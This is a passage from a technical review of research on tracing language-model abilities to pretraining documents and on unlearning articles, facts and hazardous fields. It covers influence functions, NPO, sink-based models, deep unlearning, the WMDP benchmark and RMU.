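Influence was spread unevenly across many passages. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for between 12 and 52 percent of all positive influence, depending on the query. Yet no single passage came close to explaining an answer. A score of 1 means one more copy of a passage would make the whole answer about 2.7 times as likely. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries the researchers charted had a passage with a score above 1. Because the researchers searched only part of the corpus, they may have missed more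 influential passages.

For simple facts, such as the name of the usual measure of inflation, the 100 most influential passages often contained the answer, whatever the size of the model. Model size mattered more for abstract queries. For a word problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, one highly influential passage for the smallest model came from a lawsuit over the clips on an elevator cable, while one for the largest model calculated an average number of friends. For a piece of search code with variables named A, B, C and D, an influential passage for the smallest model repeated some of those letters, while one for the largest model implemented the same search in another programming language. If this trend continues, a developer who looks for the sources of an ability by matching words will miss more of them as models grow.

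The influence also varied within a passage, often coming mostly from one phrase or sentence. This is one reason Rathi and Radford filter single tokens instead of whole documents. But token scores are harder to interpret than passage scores because the network's activity at each token also reflects the text around it, so deleting the token with the highest score may not have the largest effect.

### Factual questions and reasoning questions

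*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct comparison of facts and skills. Ruis and colleagues studied two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from the pretraining data. For each model they wrote 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model had to solve two-step arithmetic problems such as $(7-4) \times 7$, the larger one had to solve linear equations, and both had to calculate the slope of a line through two points. They then used influence functions to rank all 5 million documents for each question.

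For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55 percent of the factual questions but only 7.4 percent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 percent and zero. The factual answers often appeared in other languages, such as Spanish or Portuguese. The sample did contain mathematical answers outside the top 500 documents. In a random part of it, the researchers found answers to intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions.

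The documents that ranked highly for mathematics often demonstrated a method. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and all 20 with the larger one, the top 100 documents included an explanation of how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on the others. Most factual questions showed no such correlation, so each fact seems to have come largely from its own set of documents.

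Deleting every document that contains the answer to a problem would not remove the method, because the models learned it from other problems and from general explanations. A developer might instead be able to look for the sources that similar problems share. Ruis and colleagues found only 20 different documents in the top-100 lists that explained how to calculate a slope, and a document's influence on slope questions mostly did not predict its influence on other kinds of reasoning. But the full corpus must contain many more such explanations, and the researchers did not test whether a model trained without them would lose the skill.

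Ruis and colleagues found that individual documents usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly greater share of the total influence for reasoning questions, which runs against the idea that a skill has more sources than a fact. They suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it, though they also say that the result may be noise. Their study is stronger evidence that the sources of a skill do not contain the answers than that a skill has more sources.

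Another possible explanation of the contrast is that the decisive documents for reasoning were outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, since the documents they found were clearly relevant and a model hardly needs rare texts to learn subtraction. Searching a whole corpus is feasible. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) covered all 365 million passages used to train a model with 8 billion weights, but it traced facts, so it does not settle the question for reasoning.

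Repetition is a more serious problem. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents taught each fact, and they varied the number of those documents. For a fact taught by $N$ documents, they measured the share of these that were among the $N$ documents an attribution method ranked highest. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, this share fell from 70 to 45 percent for EK-FAC and from about 90 to below 10 percent for TRAK, another popular method.

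Part of the cause lies in the gradient. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, the gradient of the usual training error is

$$\nabla_\theta(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla_\theta\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

When $p$ is 0.99, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradient to a hundredth of the one on the right. A document that states something the model already knows well can therefore get a low score, even if it helped to teach the model that fact. One of the factual questions for Cohere's larger model was when Yale's Beinecke Library opened, and that year presumably appears far less often in training text than the result of $7-4$. Some of the contrast that Ruis and colleagues found between skills and facts may therefore be a contrast between common and rare statements. When Yu and colleagues used the gradient on the right and counted only the highest-scoring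 tokens in each document, several methods found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the responsible documents. Repeating the comparison of facts and reasoning with this correction would help to distinguish the two explanations.

Examples can also have similar gradients because they share a layout rather than a skill. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, or structured text. They then compared the gradients on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Different benchmarks with similar answer formats scored about 0.4, while the same benchmark in dissimilar formats scored about zero. Ruis and colleagues had guarded against this by adding control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but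 required no reasoning, and they mostly found no correlation among these. They concede that the layout of the reasoning steps explains some of the correlation in the real questions. Kim and colleagues also compared fine-tuning examples with each other, not pretraining documents with a model's answers. Their result is a reason to discount the correlation somewhat, but not to dismiss it.

### Facts that no document states

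Influence scores are hardest to use when no document contains what the model learned. *Connecting the Dots* created such cases on purpose. In one, GPT-3.5 had to work out from distances to other cities that "City 50337" was Paris. Across ten fine-tuned models, the answer was the right city 56 percent of the time. Using five famous cities made the task easier. When the city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Putting up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them did not help, so training had evidently combined the evidence in a way that the model could not while reading it.

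Their coin task, in which each training document reported one flip, shows more clearly how little a single document can contribute. Suppose a coin lands heads either 70 or 80 percent of the time. One head is $0.8/0.7 \approx 1.14$ times as likely at 80 percent as at 70, which is almost no evidence. The researchers calculated that even an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to choose correctly nine times out of ten, so deleting any one document, or any ten, would make little difference.

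The models learned something from the flips, but they could not report it reliably. When the researchers asked whether a biased coin landed on its favored side 70 or 80 percent of the time, every model preferred 80. But models trained on the 80 percent coins preferred it more strongly, and the researchers could use the strength of the preference to tell which coins a model had trained on for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4. The researchers thought models of that time were unlikely to piece together anything hazardous this way, because it would take far more complicated inferences.

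### What happens when whole groups of documents go

Influence estimates are useful for unlearning only if they predict what happens when a developer removes the documents. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly because a change in a model's weights does not always produce a corresponding change in its behavior. Other studies had better results. In *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, a model's factual answers changed the most when it was retrained without the documents those methods had picked out. Ruis and colleagues also removed influential examples from the fine-tuning data of a model with 7 billion weights, and its accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of random examples.

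The most detailed test of tracing a skill to its training documents comes from *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026). They trained small models from scratch, half on web text and half on generated arithmetic in four forms: worked examples, bare facts such as $88 \times 2 = 176$, explanations in words, and lines of code. The two-step problems in training had multiplication first and then addition. The 200 test problems used the opposite order, which never appeared in training, such as adding 45 to 7 and then multiplying by 3.

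Estimates of influence over a full training run were nearly useless, with a correlation of only about 0.2 with the results of retraining. The method worked over short stretches of 100 training steps, where the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. But when the researchers changed the random seed or another training setting, the ranking of individual blocks of text changed almost completely, with correlations of at most 0.09 between the old and new rankings. The pattern across the four forms of arithmetic did carry over. The exact documents that teach a model a skill may therefore vary from run to run, even when the kind of document that teaches it stays the same.

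Lee and colleagues then took a model that was just starting to solve the test problems and continued training it, removing one form of arithmetic from the data at a time. As a control, they removed the same amount of text at random.

| Text removed | Test problems solved, of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 148 |
| Explanations in words | 143.7 |
| Lines of code | 139 |
| Bare facts | 126 |
| Worked examples | 0 |

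Removing a random eighth of the text did not stop the model from learning, but removing the worked examples, which also made up an eighth, did. The other three forms of text described the same operations but could not make up for the loss. This is encouraging for removing capabilities, because an ability with many sources may still depend on one kind of source. However, the worked examples had the same layout as the test, so a model trained without them may have failed partly because it had not learned the answer format.

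The experiment also shows that influence scores can poorly predict the effect of a large deletion. Worked examples were strongly overrepresented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks, but their average score was close to zero. Adding up their scores would have suggested that they hardly mattered as a group.

Experiments on coding and mathematics with more realistic data suggest that these abilities draw on text from outside their own fields. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a project on models with fewer than a billion weights, left out one source of pretraining data at a time and measured how well the models predicted sample texts. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of general educational web pages, worsened predictions most for knowledge, mathematics and code alike. A large collection of program code helped with mathematics as well as code. An influence study of fine-tuning data,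 *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025), similarly found that examples from one of the two fields improved reasoning in the other, especially difficult mathematics and easy code.

Researchers disagree about whether code improves reasoning. Ruis and colleagues found that documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common among the most influential documents for reasoning as in the training data, and that other code was twice as common. In *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), researchers left either code or mathematics out of a corpus of 10 trillion tokens and concluded that including pure code weakens performance on knowledge-intensive tasks, particularly mathematical reasoning. The two results can be reconciled. Code was also overrepresented among the documents that Ruis and colleagues found most harmful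 to reasoning, so its overall effect could be small or negative. And because the later experiment fixed the total amount of training, leaving out code made room for other text. The experiment shows that this other text was more useful for mathematics than code was, but code may still have helped.

None of these studies traced a hazardous ability, or even laboratory science. Most looked at arithmetic, programming and general knowledge, which are among the most widely covered subjects in any large collection of text. General laboratory methods may be similar, but a specialized technique described in only a dozen papers could be more like an obscure fact.

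## Experiments on unlearning single articles, books and facts

Current methods often fail to unlearn even specific documents well, although these should be easier to unlearn than capabilities. The most common methods also damage what the model learned from other documents, and a little further training can restore what they removed. In several experiments, facts are usually harder to remove when more texts state them, although the wording and layout of those texts also matter.

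### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization

Gradient ascent runs ordinary training in reverse. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

the average log-probability of the responses in the forget set $F$, so each step makes them less likely.

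The method has no natural stopping point. In ordinary training, the factor $1-p$ shrinks the corrections as the probability $p$ of the correct token rises. This method lowers $p$, so the corrections grow instead. The factor rises from 0.01 to 0.99 as $p$ falls from 99 percent to 1 percent, so the largest corrections come after the model has already forgotten. The loss also has no lower limit. Halving a response's probability lowers the loss by the same amount whether it falls from 50 to 25 percent or from one in a billion to one in two billion.

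In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. Gradient ascent briefly brought the model closer to one trained without the authors it was meant to forget. Then, in what the paper calls catastrophic collapse, its performance on everything else quickly fell to zero and its answers turned into gibberish.

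Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from a way of training chatbots on pairs of responses, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO drops the preferred responses and treats everything in the forget set as rejected. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

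where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before unlearning and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. Differentiating gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1, so NPO begins like gradient ascent. As a response becomes less likely, its weight falls toward zero and training pushes it down less. With $\beta = 1$, a response that has become 100 times less likely has a weight of about 0.02. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, its weight is still 0.77. It reaches 0.02 only when the response is $10^{20}$ times less likely, which for an answer of 20 tokens means a tenfold drop per token. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every response and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

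NPO gave reasonable results even when the model had to forget half of TOFU's 200 authors, once Zhang and colleagues added a loss term to preserve its knowledge of the rest. Earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth of them. But TOFU is an easy test in one respect, because its authors are invented and no other text in the training data teaches the same facts about them.

Real documents overlap in what they say. Gradient ascent and NPO, if applied to the newspaper's article about the bridge closure, would make the date less likely along with the newspaper's own phrasing. Neither loss accounts for what other documents say, and a retain term protects only what the retain set covers.

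### One article among six million

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, tested this on Wikipedia. They trained models with a billion weights on its roughly 6 million articles, in seven passes, and then tried to remove single articles. To test what a model knew, they turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and had another model, GPT-5, write plausible wrong answers. They scored each fact by its truth ratio:

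$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{P(a \mid q)^{1/|a|}}{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} P(w \mid q)^{1/|w|}}.$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ is a rewording of the correct answer, $W$ is the set of wrong answers, and $|a|$ is the length of an answer in tokens. The exponents turn each probability into an average per token, so that answers aren't penalized for their length. If the correct answer averages 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.1, the truth ratio is 3. Ghosal and colleagues count a fact as known if the ratio is above 1.

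Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO), each run for up to five passes over a target article, damaged facts from similar articles about as fast as they removed the target's own. Stopping earlier would have spared the facts from similar articles but left the target's facts in place.

To avoid this, Ghosal and colleagues built a model that separates its sources during training. They changed only the network's fully connected layers, where earlier research suggests much factual knowledge is stored. Each of these layers has 500 shared neurons, which are active for every article, and a pool of 8,000 others. Each article also activates 100 neurons from the pool, which they call its sink. A random-number generator picks these neurons using the article's title as its starting value, so the same title always yields the same sink. Each neuron in the pool belongs to the sinks of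 about 75,000 articles on average, but any two articles share only about one pool neuron per layer.

Interference separates the facts unique to an article from those that many articles share, without anyone labeling them. Suppose only one article gives the year in which a village was founded. Training on that article adjusts both the shared neurons and the article's sink toward the right year. Every other article also adjusts the shared neurons and partly undoes the change, but only about one article in 80 adjusts any given neuron in the sink, so the sink learns the year first. Once the model predicts the year well, the error is too small to push the shared neurons any further, and the little they had learned fades. A fact stated in many articles accumulates in the shared neurons instead, because each article activates a different sink but the same shared neurons.

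To unlearn an article, the developer stops activating its sink. In the tests, the researchers activated the sink of the most similar other article instead. They compared the result with a model retrained without the target, and sorted the facts into three groups:

| Kind of fact | Where it appears | Retrained model | Model without the article's sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One article | Does not know it | Loses it |
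| Inferred | One article | Still answers correctly | Keeps it |
| Shared | Several articles | Still answers correctly | Keeps it |

The average truth ratios closely matched those of the retrained model in all three groups. A test that counted every correct answer as a failure to forget would have penalized even the retrained model for the inferred facts.

In a second test, Ghosal and colleagues removed the seven Harry Potter books from a model trained on those books and ordinary web text. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by topic, gave each cluster a sink, and treated the books as one more cluster. Without the books' sink, the model predicted the text of the books no better than a model trained on the web text alone. Prompts that a program had optimized to extract passages from the books also worked no better.

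The researchers then ran a relearning test, training each model on some of the books' text and measuring how well it predicted the rest. The model without the sink relearned at about the same rate as a model that had never seen the books. When they applied NPO to a standard model instead, relearning undid it within ten training steps. Most relearning tests don't include a model that never saw the data. This one does, so it is good evidence that NPO left much of the knowledge in the weights.

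The design had little effect on the model's general performance, with an average score of 0.560 on four general benchmarks, against 0.555 for a standard model of the same size. In experiments on a quarter of Wikipedia, enlarging the sinks from 50 to 250 neurons raised the average truth ratio of article-specific facts from about 1 to 5.8 without making the facts harder to remove. When sinks overlapped more, slightly more article-specific knowledge leaked into the shared neurons.

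Practical use would be harder because the developer has to define the sources before training, and Ghosal and colleagues leave open how to handle a request that matches none of them. They also haven't shown that the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Switching off a sink also leaves its contents in the weights, so anyone who has the model and knows the article's title could switch the sink back on. The paper suggests permanently zeroing the sink's neurons, but the experiments only switched sinks on and off. Each permanent deletion would remove one neuron in 80 from the pool, so with randomly chosen sinks, about 55 deletions would remove half of it.

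The method's strength, that it preserves whatever the model learns from several sources, is a drawback for removing capabilities. An ability that thousands of articles support would collect in the shared neurons and remain after any one article was deleted. To remove it, a developer would have to treat the ability's whole field as one source before training, which is closer to gradient masking than to deleting documents.

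### How often the training data states a fact

*Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) tested directly whether common facts are harder to unlearn than rare ones. The researchers trained four small models, with 20 million to 210 million weights, on 10,000 invented biographies, each giving details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. For a sixth of the people, the training data contained ten times as many biographies, with the same details in different words. The researchers also trained the models to answer questions about half of the people, none of whom had the extra biographies. By the end of training, the models correctly answered about 80 percent of the questions about the remaining people, whether their biographies were common or rare.

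The researchers then used gradient ascent to make the models forget answers about either the common or the rare group. They tested the models by asking the questions again and by giving them the beginning of a biography to complete. In the smallest model, scores on questions about employers fell below 20 percent for both groups, but the model could still complete biographies in the common group about 20 percentage points more often than in the rare group. Common facts were also harder to remove in the larger models and with SimNPO, a variant of NPO.

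The gap between the two tests widened as the models grew. Larger models stopped answering the questions but could complete more of the biographies. When the researchers instead trained the models to reply "I don't know", completion never fell below 98 percent for either group. A developer who checked only the questions would have thought the facts were gone.

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, a model whose training data is public. They collected facts about capitals, book authors and miscellaneous Wikipedia topics, and counted how often both parts of each fact appeared within 200 tokens of each other in that data. Aruba and Oranjestad appeared together about 44,000 times, while China and Beijing appeared together about 28 million times. In each collection, the median count for common facts was at least 100 times the median for rare ones.

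The model forgot the rare facts faster and more completely. For the common facts, either its accuracy on reworded questions fell less, or that accuracy did fall but the model still scored above 99 percent when asked whether the right answer was true or false.

But famous facts differ from obscure ones in more than how often they are mentioned. Far more other knowledge depends on the capital of China than on the capital of Aruba, so entanglement could explain some of the difference. The counts are also rough, since a passage can mention Dublin and Ireland without saying that one is the capital of the other. The invented biographies are better evidence because the researchers controlled the number of copies. Even the median rare capital appeared near its country's name about 4,900 times, and the median rare book near its author's name 124 times, so the experiment cannot show how hard it is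 to remove a technique that only a dozen papers describe.

The number of times a text appears is also hard to interpret without knowing the size of the training data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models with 1 billion or 8 billion weights on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of ordinary text. They added book passages, biographies and test questions, and randomly chose how many times each would appear (0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256). How well a model memorized a text depended on how often it appeared relative to everything else, so the same number of copies led to weaker memorization in the larger dataset.

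This should help with a single password, which makes up a smaller share of the text as a developer collects more. It would help less with virology, because a developer who collects five times as many web pages will probably collect about five times as many pages on virology.

Timing also affects whether a model retains a text. When Wei and colleagues inserted texts only early in training, the models could later forget them. This is relevant to Ken Ziyu Liu's question of whether early or late examples are easier to remove, though it concerns forgetting during training rather than deliberate unlearning. A single document seen early may be forgotten without any intervention, but the sources of a capability usually appear throughout training, so later ones reinforce what the model learned from earlier ones.

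### How the training data words a fact

The common biographies that Krishnan and colleagues used were reworded versions, not exact copies, and rewording could itself affect unlearning. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, started from two plausible but conflicting predictions. Learning a fact in several wordings might make it harder to remove, because the unlearning method has to suppress all of them. It might instead make the fact easier to remove, because earlier research suggests that a model stores a fact in a more organized way after reading it in several wordings.

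They fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma2-2B on the same facts in different wordings. Some models learned 862 facts about an invented family, and others learned TOFU's answers about invented authors. Each fact appeared in either one wording or three. The researchers then removed some of the facts with gradient ascent or with a method called a task vector. That method trains a copy of the model on the target facts until it has overlearned them, records how the weights changed, and moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

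$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{overfit}} - \theta_{\text{original}}).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the unlearning. The researchers varied the strength of each method and used a score to summarize the trade-off between forgetting the targets and keeping other facts. A score of 0.5 means the model lost both at the same rate, and a higher score is better.

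Each prediction held in its own setting. Compared with when every fact had one wording, the target facts were harder to remove when only they had several wordings. Removal worked better when only the other facts had several wordings, and also when all the facts did. The common group in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment resembles the first case, and their result is consistent with it.

Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri take the result for fully reworded data as support for the idea of organized storage. But rewording strengthens both the targets and the facts that should survive, so a simpler explanation is that the benefit to the survivors outweighs the added difficulty of removing the targets. Under either explanation, how hard a fact is to remove depends on how well the model has learned everything else, as well as on the number of texts behind the fact. A hazardous field probably resembles the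 first setting when many texts describe it and few cover the harmless knowledge nearby. Where many texts cover both, as in much of biology, it may resemble the setting in which everything was reworded.

The layout of the text had a larger effect. In most of these experiments, each training text stated a single fact, which is rarely true of real writing. When the researchers put several facts into each paragraph and tried to remove only one or a few of them, the score fell to about 0.5 in nearly every case, compared with about 0.6 or more for separate texts. The methods hardly distinguished the target from the other facts in the paragraph. Removing all the facts in a paragraph together worked better, and so did removing individual facts when each was in its own sentence.

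This suggests that whole documents are easier to unlearn than details within them, because training presents a document as a unit. Removing a home address from a biography while keeping the career requires a separation that the model may never have made. Dangerous details in a scientific paper usually pose the same problem, since they are surrounded by text that legitimate users want the model to know. However, all of this evidence comes from fine-tuned models, and the researchers themselves say that nobody has yet confirmed it for knowledge from pretraining.

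### Deleting a fact and whatever implies it

Removing a fact is harder still when the model must also lose the other facts that imply it. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning four models, with 1.3 billion to 8 billion weights, on their invented family and then trying to remove 55 of its relationships, one at a time. They used gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and Who's Harry Potter, a method that lowers the probability of words that an overtrained copy of the model favors.

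They scored each method on recall and accuracy. If $U$ is the set of facts that a method removed, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the collection of minimal sets whose removal would block every derivation of the target, then

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^* \in \mathcal{M}} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}.$$

Accuracy is the share of the facts outside the best-matching set that the model still knows. No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Among results with a recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy was 0.77, for gradient ascent on Llama2-7B, so removing one relationship also removed nearly a quarter of the model's other facts. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. With gradient ascent on the two largest models, accuracy was above 0.8 for biographical facts but about 0.6 for family relationships.

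Even a recall of 0.8 may not be enough. If a minimal set contains ten facts and a method removes eight, the remaining two may still let someone derive the target, because every fact in a minimal set must be removed. The methods failed when they had to remove the right supporting facts along with the target, and no others. They were not simply too weak to remove a fact, since gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss.

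A more recent method, from *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), chooses those facts in advance. The experiments used facts about Harry Potter characters that two much larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, had already learned. To remove the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings, the method looks for chains of facts that connect them, for instance through their father. It prompts the model about Ron, then follows up on every name in the answer and any names it can decode from the model's internal activity. After discarding chains that don't really imply that the two are siblings, it looks for sets of facts whose removal would break every remaining chain, and chooses the set in which the model has the least total confidence.

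They compared three choices of what to remove for 100 target facts: the targets alone, the targets with every supporting fact, and the targets with the cheapest cut. The forgetting score measures how far the chains have broken down, and the second score is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same. With gradient ascent, the results were:

| Model | Facts removed | Forgetting | Nearby answers unchanged | Reasoning test |
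|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.894 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | All supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Cheapest cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.886 |
| Gemma4-31B | Targets only | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| Gemma4-31B | All supporting facts | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gemma4-31B | Cheapest cut | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

On Gemma, the cut broke more chains than removing the targets alone and did little further damage. Removing every supporting fact gave a perfect forgetting score only because it ruined the model. That model still scored 0.738 on a standard test of general knowledge, compared with 0.760 before unlearning, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the damage.

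Accidental damage to nearby facts also raises the forgetting score, because a chain counts as broken if the model gets any one of its facts wrong. This may partly explain why removing only the targets already scored 0.799 on Qwen. In the Wikipedia experiment, the same kind of damage counted as a failure. The score also comes from multiple-choice answers, which cannot show whether a little further training would bring the facts back.

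The method measures the loss from removing a fact by the model's confidence in it. That confidence doesn't reflect how many people need the fact, so the method could remove something obscure but important. Its search also misses chains. It found 1,376 valid chains on Gemma, while a search of a fact network built from the books found 2,794.

Unlearning also became less successful as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average forgetting score across five unlearning methods was 0.99 for 50 targets, 0.92 for 100 and 0.73 for 200, and a dangerous field contains far more than 200 relevant facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that the score may have fallen because the search found a smaller share of the chains for the added targets.

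A request to delete an article only has to identify the article, because the retraining standard lets a model keep anything it can learn or infer from the remaining articles. A fact is much harder to specify, since the request must also cover everything that implies it, and a capability is harder still. But gradient ascent and NPO did not limit their effects to the article, and the method that did had to be in place before training began.

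## Experiments on unlearning hazardous fields after training

Several unlearning methods can lower a model's score on questions about a hazardous field almost to guessing level, but in most experiments much of the knowledge remained in the weights. One newer method seems to remove short facts more durably, though its developers had to list each fact in advance. None of these experiments tested whether a model could carry out a hazardous project from start to finish after unlearning.

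### The WMDP benchmark

Until 2024, developers tested their models for dangerous knowledge mostly in private, so outside researchers had no common measure of whether unlearning worked. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Academics and consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

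The writers started from the steps an attacker would have to take. In cybersecurity, these run from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. Questions about the most dangerous details would help attackers, so they asked about precursors, components and neighboring topics instead. They also dropped any question an expert flagged as sensitive.

The benchmark therefore measures hazardous knowledge only indirectly. To check how well it does so, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a reasonable substitute, at least in biology.

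It is less clear how well a score measures the ability to act. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. The inference from a low score is reasonable for a model that never learned the material, but weaker for an unlearned model, which may have kept the knowledge and stopped using it.

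Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were unsure whether the reduction in risk would be worth the loss of general ability. This was a judgment rather than an experimental result, but it shows that researchers had trouble deciding what to remove as soon as they tried to unlearn whole fields.

### Representation misdirection

Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token it processes. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular responses, while representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces.

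Let $M_\theta(x)$ be the activations that text $x$ produces at one chosen layer of the model being changed, and $M_0(x)$ those in a frozen copy of the original. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the method, it picks a random direction $u$ and a length $c$. It then minimizes a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\,\lVert M_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\,\lVert M_\theta(x_r) - M_0(x_r)\rVert^2 .$$

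The first term pushes the model's activations on hazardous text $x_f$ toward a meaningless target. The second term keeps its activations on harmless text $x_r$ unchanged, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a hazardous sentence produces $(3, -1)$, and the random target is $(6, 8)$. The first term starts at $9 + 81 = 90$, and training reduces it by moving the sentence's activations toward the target. If a harmless sentence produces $(3, -0.9)$, the second term penalizes any change to its activations. The network then has to produce very different activations for two sentences it originally represented almost identically, and it may fail to move the first or to keep the second in place.

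Li and colleagues' scores below are for contrastive unlearn tuning (CUT), a close relative of RMU with the same two terms but a less arbitrary target. To find that target, they told the original model that it was a novice in a subject, then that it was an expert, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. CUT moves the model's activations on hazardous text in the direction of that difference. They trained the model with CUT on scientific papers and passages from the code-sharing site GitHub, not on the benchmark's questions.

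In the table, MMLU is a general test covering 57 subjects, and MT-Bench measures conversational ability. All scores except MT-Bench's are percentages, and random guessing would score 25. Selective Synaptic Dampening is the method that removed the pixel mark in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 65.5 | 42.9 | 58.5 | 7.33 |
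| Zephyr-7B, Selective Synaptic Dampening | 55.2 | 34.0 | 41.5 | 5.48 |
| Zephyr-7B, CUT | 29.3 | 24.9 | 57.0 | 7.20 |
| Yi-34B, original | 76.3 | 45.8 | 72.9 | 7.65 |
| Yi-34B, CUT | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.0 | 7.11 |

The MMLU average hides damage to subjects close to the target. Zephyr kept its knowledge of college biology and college computer science but lost much of what it knew about introductory virology and computer security. The retain set was Wikipedia text, which does little to protect such subjects. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but they found that CUT worked better without them. The texts were so entangled with the target material that training on them tended to teach the model what it was supposed to forget.

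The researchers tested whether CUT had merely hidden the knowledge by training a simple classifier to pick out the right answer from the model's activations. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as a sign that the knowledge was not just hidden. But such a classifier can miss knowledge that is in the weights and no longer reaches the activations. Other researchers later got hazardous answers out of RMU models with prompts alone.

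### Whether the facts have left the weights

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a stricter test. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question nobody could work out from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let $U(\theta)$ be the weights after unlearning. The information is gone if and only if

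$$I\big(U(\theta);\,Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different.

Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They collected facts that do not help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made a model unlearn them all. They then retrained the model on 628 questions, four fifths of the total, and tested it on the remaining 157. A model cannot work out when the World Health Organization was founded from the dates of 628 other events. If it can answer after this training, unlearning must have suppressed the answer without removing it from the weights.

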